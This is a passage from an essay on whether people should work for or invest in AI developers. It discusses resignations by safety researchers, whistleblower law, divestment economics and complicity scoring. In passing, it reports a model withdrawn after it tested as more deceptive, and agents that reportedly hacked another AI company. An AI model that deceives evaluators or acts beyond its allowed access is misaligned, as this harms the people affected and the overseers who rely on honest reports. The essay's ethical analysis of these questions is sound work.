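Even if Ingrid is right to stay, she may still be doing something wrong. In *Political Action* (1973), the philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and should still feel guilty, because he had done something terrible to a human being. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Critics find it contradictory, since it seems nobody can be guilty of doing what they ought to do. But a justified act can leave somebody with a fair complaint. If you miss a friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you have done the right thing and you still owe your friend an apology.

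If Ingrid's hands are dirty, she owes something to the people her employer endangers. She should help the company no more than her purpose requires, for instance by refusing to appear in its advertising. She should be honest about what the company is doing, and she should leave if her work stops serving her purpose. Walzer was writing about politicians, who can say that voters chose them to make such decisions. The public didn't choose Ingrid, so she has a reason to support laws that would take decisions about catastrophic risk out of her employer's hands.

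Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher describe a related problem in *The AI ethicist's dilemma*. A researcher who discovers that social media are doing harm could reach the most people by posting about it there, but every successful post makes the platform more valuable. They conclude that people who want to change large technology companies will sometimes undermine their own aim if they use only the tools those companies provide, and they recommend also considering political and more disruptive methods, perhaps in combination. In Ingrid's case, journalists quote her because of where she works, and her frankness makes the company look open and responsible. She could reduce this effect by also giving evidence to legislators who want to restrain the company.

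Whether Ingrid's work serves its purpose depends largely on what her company does with her results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, the company's head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Outside testers with later access might have discovered this only after the public was using the model. If Ingrid's company has ever held back a model because of her tests, she has a good reason to stay. If it has released every model on schedule regardless of what she found, she should probably take the job at the institute.

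### People who left in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, did the same kind of work as Daniel. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he left the industry and that he described the companies' safety work as real but inadequate given the pressure they are under. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, his resignation is better evidence of what he believes than of how Anthropic behaves.

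Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition makes every developer invest too little in safety. He also says that many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may replace them if they stop. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that the main obstacles are political will and the fear of antitrust law. But he doubts that the public will demand restraint while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. He was about to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems independently.

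Josh Engels made the same move from Google DeepMind, although he had enjoyed working on its safety team. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thinks the stakes are so high. He wrote that he didn't know the exact probability of immense harm within five years, but thought it high enough to make this the world's most important problem. At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether researchers are on track to solve it. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned, and DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he wants to help more people work on reducing the danger.

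Benton and Engels stayed in safety work, so their choice is directly relevant to Ingrid's. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, analysed more than 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Outsiders can therefore get detailed evidence, at least after an incident. In September, Amodei proposed giving independent auditors the same access to future models that employees have. If developers did this, Ingrid would lose her best reason for preferring the company to the institute.

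David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including those for 12 major models. He resigned around the beginning of October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures are getting worse. He wanted developers to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the moment needs a humility that "isn't natural" for people who succeeded through extreme confidence. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said speaking out was his own decision.

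Others left over different concerns. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February because it was introducing ads to ChatGPT, whose users have confided in it on an enormous scale. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic after constantly feeling pressure to set aside what mattered most, and planned to study poetry.

OpenAI answered Robinson by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the first claim. Anthropic's best-known answer to Coxon came from Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger but said publicly that he believed the company was "trying its best". OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules the day after Coxon's announcement (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks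 after quitting*). The companies and their critics therefore agree on quite a lot, and disagree mainly about whether the companies may continue at this speed until there are rules.

People often compare these departures with that of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he had joined because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first and thought only a rival bomb could deter him. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason he was leaving. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

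Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and because he left quietly, it couldn't persuade anyone else to follow. But he had a clear idea of what would make his work unjustified, and he left when it happened. Some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Carlsmith thinks only the danger that others will build superintelligence could justify a company's trying to build it. Anyone who accepts this should follow Rotblat's example and keep checking whether rivals are still close, and whether they would stop if the company did.

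### How many workers object

Resignations are a poor measure of how common moral objections are, because most people who object stay. In 2019 the think tank Doteveryone surveyed about 1,000 technology workers in the UK. It found that 28 percent had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, as had 59 percent of those who worked on AI. Of the workers who had seen such decisions, 18 percent left their companies as a result, or about 5 percent of the whole sample.

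AI researchers' opinions of military work vary a great deal with the kind of work. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed them working on military logistics. When Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 American AI professionals for Georgetown University, 38 percent felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department and 39 percent were neutral. Workers who protest against military contracts may therefore be a minority, even among people who care about ethics.

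*It's about power* (2023) examines what happens to such concerns. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and others who work on software, and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers with secure, well-paid jobs often felt unable to change anything, and people with visas or families to worry about felt even less able to. None of these surveys focused on the staff of AI developers, and all predate the events of 2026, so we can't infer from them how many of Daniel's colleagues share his fears.

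Professional codes support objectors but can't protect them. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computer scientists, tells its members to avoid harm and to report signs of risk in the systems they work on, and says they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so the association can't stop a researcher from practising the way a medical board can stop a doctor. In 2018, McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas and found that reminding them of the association's code made no significant difference to their answers.

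### Between silence and resignation

An employee can object without resigning, most simply by refusing a particular task. In 2018, a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. Refusal works best when the task is specific and few people can do it. Daniel could refuse to train a model that had failed its safety tests, but refusing all work that makes models more powerful would leave him with nothing to do in his job.

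He could also ask to join Ingrid's team. He would keep his pay and shares, so he has a reason to suspect his own enthusiasm. If his complicity fell to 0.4, like hers, he could still have a duty to give up 18 points, and he would lose only 15 by leaving. To justify staying, he would therefore have to show that his safety work did enough good. He might also have to make sure he kept doing safety work, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other positions.

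An employee who objects internally gives up less than one who resigns, but managers can ignore the objection. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, is the most detailed recent account of this happening. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which would have included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract terms and ways to enforce them. Demis Hassabis, the head of the company, passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied. Google signed a deal a few weeks later, and Turner left in June without another job.

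Turner reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but might care about losing ten who were very hard to replace, or even one. He tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to leave. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. Dean left Google in August, though no public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

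Turner concludes that trying to influence a company from inside doesn't work, because the employees who objected didn't win a single binding restriction. This is strong evidence about one company and one contract, but it doesn't show that inside influence always fails, since OpenAI's testers seem to have stopped a model a few months later. A plausible explanation is that managers are more willing to listen to safety staff who report a faulty product than to employees who object to a customer.

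Workers have more power when they act together. In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the protest affected Google more than the military, but Google did withdraw its support, as the employees had asked.

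Later protests have been less successful. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 Google DeepMind workers, about 5 percent of the lab's staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. Google had fired about 50 employees that spring after sit-ins over its work for the Israeli government. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter against military use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous killing. Engadget counted more than 450 names, about half anonymous, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later counted nearly 1,000. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026) reports that about 600 Google employees opposed the company's own deal, but Google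 signed it anyway.

Google had more to lose by giving in to its staff than it did in 2018, because the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing its terms. Google had also shown since then that it would fire protesters. The July 2026 statement on pacing AI had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories, so employees weren't defying anyone by signing it. Employees who want to slow down a company whose leaders disagree will probably need something like the conditional promise to resign that Daniel and his colleagues might make.

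### Whistleblowing and the law

If an employer hides a danger, an employee may have to tell someone outside the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher who reports that her company is doing extremely dangerous but legal work may therefore have no protection.

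California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

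The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That almost certainly includes Ingrid but probably not Daniel, and certainly not Walter, even if he happened to hear about a danger. Another California law protects nearly any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, or who refuses to take part in one, but it wouldn't help Daniel if he reported a danger that involved no violation. The European Union planned to extend its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI law from August 2026.

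Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime or other violation, but this doesn't give employees a general right to publish secrets. Someone who sends the same documents to a newspaper takes a much greater legal risk. Days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they were safety researchers. Outsiders don't know what the three did, so they can't tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or silencing its critics. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and offers much less certain protection to people who protest about what their company sells.

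Employees can often say more once they have left, although their contracts may still restrict them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him his shares. OpenAI abandoned the practice after a public outcry. Employees who plan to leave should therefore have a lawyer read their contract and share agreement before they tell their manager. Those who mean to stay, but have promised to leave if things go wrong, should do the same, because their promise is worth more if they will be free to explain why they left.

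## Investing in an AI developer

Constance invested $500,000 in the San Francisco developer, which helped it rent its first chips. Joyce never chose to invest in AI, but she owns a little of the industry because her pension fund buys nearly everything. To decide what either of them owes, we need to know how an investor's money helps a company.

### How money reaches a developer

Constance bought new shares in a private round, in which a company sells shares to a few chosen investors. Developers also borrow, sometimes through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

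When a company first sells shares to the public, some of the money may go to its earlier investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that investors paid $81.3 billion for about 980 million shares at $83 each, and that six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, invested another $26 billion privately. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that about 956 million of the shares were new, which brought the company roughly $79.4 billion. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million for about $2 billion.

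Trading opened at $111.50. From then on, buyers paid other investors and helped Anthropic mainly by supporting its share price. They also rewarded its earlier investors. Constance might not have risked $500,000 on a company with eleven people and rented chips if she had thought nobody would ever buy her shares.

Savers in an index fund don't choose which shares it buys. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, on 21 December. Funds and other products that follow the index are worth more than $800 billion and may have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. A saver with $10,000 in one of these funds, who may never learn of the purchase, will then own about $75 of Anthropic.

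Joyce's exposure is mostly to Anthropic's larger owners. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon made up 10 percent of the MSCI World index, which covers 1,248 companies in rich countries, at the end of October (MSCI 2026). Meta, which also trains its own models, added 1.5 percent. AI holdings make up a similar share of Joyce's pension, $18,000 of $180,000.

Broader definitions give much higher figures. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 AI-related companies that make up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. His list includes chipmakers and eight utilities. A saver who avoided all of them would give up almost half the index.

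However, most of what these companies do isn't AI development. Amazon and Google each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offer price. If Joyce's whole pension followed the MSCI World index, she would own about two billionths of each company, and about $400 of Anthropic through them. The rest of her money in Amazon is in shops, warehouses and data centres.

### How much Anthropic needs investors

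Anthropic updated its filing for the share sale on 2 November. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

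The company's net loss of $23.3 billion overstates how much money it needs. Most of the loss came from its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so does the right to make that exchange, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take 13 years to bring in $895.4 billion in revenue.

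Anthropic could therefore have paid the next year's bills without selling any shares in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it has spent very little of what it raised, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. But nearly all its savings came from investors. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the total raised since its founding at $141.1 billion. Suppliers would also hesitate to reserve hundreds of billions of dollars of chips and data centres for a company that couldn't raise more. Anthropic now needs investors' money more to convince suppliers that it can meet such large commitments than to pay salaries.

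One more buyer in November hardly mattered, because demand was higher than the company had planned for. It first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $61 billion at the midpoint. Together, investors let it raise $20 billion more, but if any one of them had stayed away, another would probably have bought the same shares. Constance's position was different, because a company with eleven employees and no money for chips may not have had anyone else to ask.

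### Whether selling shares changes anything

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied divestment in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They asked how much more a company has to offer investors if some people refuse to hold its shares. Other investors must then hold more of them than they would like, so they demand a higher return. A company that has to offer a higher return should give up its least profitable projects. If all shares are equally volatile, we can write a simplified version of their result as

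rise in required return = P × W × (1 − R²) × F ÷ (1 − F)

P is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. W is the targeted companies' share of the market, R is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and F is the fraction of investors' wealth owned by those who refuse to hold the targeted shares. A high correlation weakens divestment because the targeted shares are close substitutes for the others, so ordinary investors hardly mind holding more of them.

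Suppose P is 5 percent, AI companies make up 12 percent of the market, the correlation is 0.8, and investors with 5 percent of all wealth sell.

0.05 × 0.12 × 0.36 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.0001

The required return rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A developer that expects a data centre to earn 15 percent a year won't cancel it because investors want 10.01 percent instead of 10. Even if investors with half of all wealth refused to invest, the rise would be only about a fifth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of the effect of ethical investing was even smaller. They calculated that a change of more than one percentage point would require ethical investors to own over 80 percent of all investable wealth. They also could not detect an effect on companies' cost of capital from entering or leaving an index of socially responsible firms.

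Their model assumes that other investors care only about risk and return and readily buy whatever looks cheap. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argued in 2021 that real investors respond much less to prices, partly because many funds must hold fixed proportions of shares and bonds. Gabaix and Koijen estimated that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about five dollars. Moving a dollar from one company's shares to another's seems to have a smaller effect, perhaps one dollar.

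On that estimate, someone who sells $1 million of a developer's shares lowers its market value by $1 million. If the developer then issues new shares equal to 5 percent of the company, it raises $50,000 less. Selling existing shares would therefore have about a twentieth of the effect of withholding the same amount from a private round that nobody else would fill. That effect is far larger than Berk and van Binsbergen's model implies, though Joyce's $400 stake in Anthropic would still provide the company with only about $20.

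Later research on pollution also suggests that divestment may affect companies more than they thought, though not necessarily for the better. Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh studied what managers tell investors about their companies' cost of capital. They found that after sustainable investing grew rapidly around 2016, green companies came to believe that their capital cost about one percentage point less than polluters' did. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tend to pollute more when money becomes more expensive for them, perhaps because cleaner methods take years to pay off. Similarly, an AI developer short of cash might release a model early or cut its testing.

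Amodei made a related argument on the day of Anthropic's share sale. He said that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and that its improved finances strengthened its resolve. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining, which a company close to bankruptcy could hardly have afforded. But the same money pays for the chips that will train its next models, so this argument supports funding a developer only if it uses its wealth mostly to take more time over safety.

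Divestment might work better by changing opinion. When Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury studied the campaign against fossil fuels in 2013, they expected it to do more damage through stigma than by depriving companies of money. A stigmatised industry may find it harder to recruit staff and block new laws. This gives a university or a church a reason to announce that it is selling, but it hardly applies to Joyce, whose sale nobody would notice.

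### Selling or voting

Shareholders can also try to change a company by voting. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared voting with selling shares, using a model in which a company can pay to avoid harming others.

Suppose a precaution would cost a company's shareholders $10 billion and prevent $50 billion of harm to other people. Joyce owns two billionths of the company, so the precaution would cost her $20. She cares about strangers, but only a thousandth as much as about herself. If hers were the deciding vote, she would weigh her $20 against harm that matters to her as much as losing $50 million herself. She should vote for the precaution, and so should nearly every other small shareholder who cares about strangers at all. If they sold their shares instead, each would give up something whether or not the company changed, and selfish investors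 would buy many of the shares.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales concluded that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, whereas selling shares does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are completely selfish, selling is more effective than voting, but neither usually achieves the best outcome.

The model assumes that investors own small parts of many companies, understand the harm, and can bind the managers by a majority vote. Investors in Anthropic can't bind its managers this way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so the founders can win those votes even if every other shareholder wants a precaution. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors.

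Alphabet's founders also hold special shares with extra votes, and recent shareholder proposals there show how much difference the extra votes make. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee counted about 55 AI proposals that shareholders filed at American and Canadian companies in 2024 and 2025. For some of these proposals, they give both the overall vote and the independent vote, which excludes company insiders.

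| Company and year | What shareholders asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | A study of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% overall, 37.7% of independent votes |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Yearly reports on AI misinformation | 45.7% of independent votes |
| Meta, 2024 | Yearly reports on AI misinformation | 53.6% of independent votes |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Yearly reports on AI misinformation | 21% overall |
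| Netflix, 2024 | A report on its use and oversight of AI | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use and oversight of AI | 37.5% |
| Amazon, 2025 | A plan for meeting climate goals while building data centres | 20% |

Assuming no insider supported the 2025 proposal at Alphabet, independent shareholders cast only about 38 percent of the votes, so it would have failed even if all of them had backed it.

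A defeated proposal can still embarrass a company, and the threat of a vote sometimes achieves more than the vote. The trade union federation that wanted Disney and Comcast to report on AI withdrew its proposals after reaching agreements with them. But nearly all these proposals were requests for information about present harms. None of the votes in the table would have made a company delay a model or let outsiders test it before release, so we can learn little from them about whether shareholders could reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

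Joyce's fund manager casts her votes for her, though some managers now let savers choose between several voting policies.

### Profiting from a wrong

Even if neither selling nor voting does much, it may still matter which companies people invest in. In *The Ethics of Investing* (1987), the philosopher William Irvine rejected the simple principle that it is wrong to invest in a company that does wrong. He thought it better to ask whether an investment enables the company to do wrong. By this test, Constance needs to justify her investment, but somebody who buys her shares from her probably doesn't.

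One objection is that people who buy existing shares collectively enable companies. Early investors fund young companies because they expect to sell their shares one day, so if nobody would buy existing shares in dangerous companies, few people would buy new ones. Irvine's test may therefore excuse each buyer for something that all of them make possible. The reply, as with Daniel's colleagues, is that one buyer can't make the others stop. Joakim Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 study of ethical investing, also doubted that avoiding shares on the stock market achieves much, and thought investors should look for more effective ways to help.

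Another objection is that profiting from a wrong can be bad even if doing so doesn't help the wrong happen. Suppose a trader learns that a chemical company is about to save money by dumping poison in a river. He can't stop it, so he buys shares from a stranger and sells them a month later at a profit. His trades don't make the river any dirtier, but he has made money from the poisoning, and most people would think he should give up the profit.

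An undertaker also makes money when somebody commits murder, but he does nothing wrong. One difference is that the murderer doesn't kill for the undertaker's benefit, while managers are supposed to run a company at least partly for the benefit of its shareholders. The trader accepts a share of what the company gained by dumping the poison. Likewise, if a developer rushes out a model to raise its profits, its shareholders accept a share of what it gained by endangering people.

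This reason applies to small holdings as well as large ones, but it is weaker when the owner doesn't know about the wrong or can't easily avoid benefiting from it. Anthropic's new shareholders can't claim they didn't know about the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus warned them that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in some circumstances. In November the company added that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Joyce is unlikely to have read either warning, and her fund bought her shares in Alphabet long before they were issued.

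Owners also have a motive to hope the wrong continues. If Constance's company slowed down for two years, the world might be safer, but her $40 million might shrink to $20 million. She may sincerely want caution, but her financial stake makes her a poor judge of how much is enough.

### Keeping the shares and giving away the gains

Some people who fear AI deliberately buy shares in AI companies. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in 2017 that a charity may do more good by investing in the companies it opposes, a strategy advocates call mission hedging. For example, an environmental charity has more damage to deal with when oil companies thrive, and its shares in those companies would provide money when it was most useful.

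To apply the idea to AI, suppose a donor has $100,000 and thinks AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Ordinary shares will grow to $150,000 either way. AI shares will grow to $250,000 if progress is fast and shrink to $50,000 if it is slow, so their average is also $150,000. But each dollar spent on safety does twice as much good if progress is fast.

Ordinary shares: (0.5 × 150,000 × 2) + (0.5 × 150,000 × 1) = 225,000

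AI shares: (0.5 × 250,000 × 2) + (0.5 × 50,000 × 1) = 275,000

AI shares therefore do 22 percent more good, even though they earn no more money on average. If the donor buys existing shares, the developer gains very little.

A serious weakness of the argument is that if AI advances very quickly, there may be no time to turn money into useful research, and money would be worthless after a catastrophe. In this example, ordinary shares would be the better choice if a dollar did only half as much good when progress was fast as when it was slow. A safety organisation that depends on AI shares also has a financial reason to soften its criticism of AI companies. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for donation matching suggests this could soon become a real problem, because some of the charities it helps to fund may work on AI safety.

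Holding shares and donating the gains answers the complaint about profiting, provided that the donor gives the money away. Because it is easy to promise this and later find a reason to wait, a serious donor should make a binding commitment now, for instance by putting the shares in a charitable fund that can't return them. Even then, this defence covers only existing shares. Someone who puts new money into a company that badly needs it helps the company immediately, and any donation comes later.

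### Standards that investors have written

Large investors already have rules for deciding when to stop supporting a company. Much of the groundwork for these rules came from *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, a report by the United Nations' adviser on business and human rights (Ruggie, 2008). Ruggie defined complicity as knowingly contributing to another's abuse of human rights. He distinguished a company's impact, the harm its activities or relationships are causing, from its leverage, its power over others who cause harm or could prevent it. He thought leverage alone didn't make a company responsible, because a company would then have to answer for harms it hadn't contributed to.

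The UN's Guiding Principles of 2011 turned these ideas into three levels of involvement. A business that causes harm must stop and help to repair it. One that contributes to harm must stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help with the repair. If it is only linked to the harm through a business relationship, it should use its leverage but doesn't owe the repair. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more, and if it can't, consider ending the relationship. The more severe the harm, the sooner it needs to see a change.

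In 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explained how its similar rules apply to institutional investors. Even a small shareholding can link an investor to harm. Investors usually won't be contributing to the harm, but those with a lot of control over a company may be. Because a big fund can't investigate every company at once, it should start with the most severe risks. The OECD treats divestment as a last resort for when engagement has failed, has no realistic chance of working, or the harm is too severe.

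These rules suit both Constance and Joyce quite well, though they were not written for them. Constance contributed, so she owes some repair as well as restraint. Joyce's fund is only linked to the developer, and the fund's manager has far more leverage than she does.

Norway's state pension fund, which is worth about $2 trillion, has used a stricter test. Its rules allow it to exclude a company if there is an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to, or is responsible for, serious wrongs such as grave violations of human rights. The test is about future risk, so an ethics council considers how likely further violations are, how bad they would be, and what the company is doing to prevent them. A final category covers other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. The wording does not rule out applying this category to a risk of extinction, though the council would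 need much better evidence of the probability than anyone has.

The fund's experience also shows why large investors find it hard to exclude AI companies. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a committee, due to report by October 2026, reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell shares in some of the biggest technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because of their work for Israel. The fund would no longer resemble the whole market. If investors suspend a rule when it threatens their largest holdings, those companies have little reason to worry about it.

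Pension trustees face a further limit because their fiduciary duty requires them to manage the money in the members' interests. In the UK, the Law Commission concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on a moral concern if they have good reason to think members share it and there is no risk of significant financial harm to the fund. American law is less permissive. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its investment manager's environmental and social aims influence its pension plan.

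But fiduciary duty allows trustees to consider the risk of a catastrophe. A fund that owns part of nearly every company would lose far more from a disaster than it could gain from one reckless developer, and the disaster could kill the members whose pensions the fund is meant to pay. Trustees therefore have a financial reason to press all developers for caution at once. The duty binds only the trustees, so Joyce can accept a smaller pension for moral reasons.

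### What Constance and Joyce should do

On the sliding scale, people must withdraw their support if doing so is no harder than K × C × S, where K is 50, C is their complicity, and S is the severity, set at 0.9. But Constance can't take back her original investment, so C should include only the complicity she would end by selling.

Her earlier scores were 0.4 for contribution, 0.7 for responsibility and 0.5 for shared purpose. If we use the responsibility score for knowledge, the three average 0.53. If she sold, she would no longer support the share price or have a stake in the company's growth. If that lowered her contribution to 0.3 and her shared purpose to zero, the average would fall by 0.2, to 0.33.

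50 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9

If Constance paid 30 percent tax on her gain of $39.5 million, she would keep about $28 million, but she would lose any further growth. This might be a sacrifice of 2 points, since hardly anything in her life would have to change. So she must sell, unless she can do enough good by holding.

The investor thinks her stake lets her influence the company, because the founders listen to her. But they listen because she backed them when they had eleven employees, and selling shares wouldn't change that. She could sell nine-tenths of her stake and still attend shareholders' meetings with the remaining $4 million of shares. She should then ask for something specific, such as letting independent testers examine each model before its release, and sell the rest if the company hasn't agreed within a year. If the founders stop taking her calls as soon as she sells, she will have learned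 that her influence was weak.

Whether she may keep the proceeds depends partly on when she concluded that the company was wrongly endangering everyone. Suppose her stake was worth $10 million then and is worth $40 million now. Like the innocent Susan with the stolen car, she has some claim to what she gained before she knew. Her claim to the other $30 million is much weaker, because she could have sold and chose to keep profiting. In the United States, she could give $30 million of shares to a public charity, which could sell them without paying capital gains tax. If she then sold the rest, she would have about $7 million after tax. The charity should be independent of the company, or her gift might help fund the company's work.

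Employees who own shares have the same reasons to sell, but they may have to wait. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent immediately. A researcher who resigns in December does nothing wrong by holding shares until the spring if she can't sell them sooner.

Joyce scores 0.1 each for contribution and responsibility and zero for shared purpose, so her complicity is about 0.07.

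50 × 0.07 × 0.9 ≈ 3

The alternative fund would cost her an extra $720 in the first year, and the difference would grow. If both funds earned 5 percent a year before charges, she would have about $369,000 at 67 in her present fund and $348,000 in the alternative. Losing $21,000 from a modest pension might be a sacrifice of 4 points. That is more than the 3 points she would have to accept, so Joyce may stay where she is, though the scores are too rough for a 1-point difference to settle the matter. If it is reasonable for her to count only the harms that AI has already done, severity might be 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the most she would have to accept would be less than 1 point.

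She could also do more good with $720 than by changing funds. Giving it to a group that helps schools deal with faked photographs might make a noticeable difference to some pupils, but no AI developer would notice that she had moved her pension.

Joyce should still write to her pension scheme, which takes only an hour, to ask how the fund's manager votes on AI and whether the scheme could offer a cheaper fund without AI companies. A single letter may achieve nothing, but a scheme with 10,000 members like her manages $1.8 billion, enough to bargain with a fund manager over charges. If the scheme found a fund that charged 0.2 percent, switching would cost her $180 in the first year, perhaps 1 point. On the assumption that the developer is endangering everyone, she would then have to switch.
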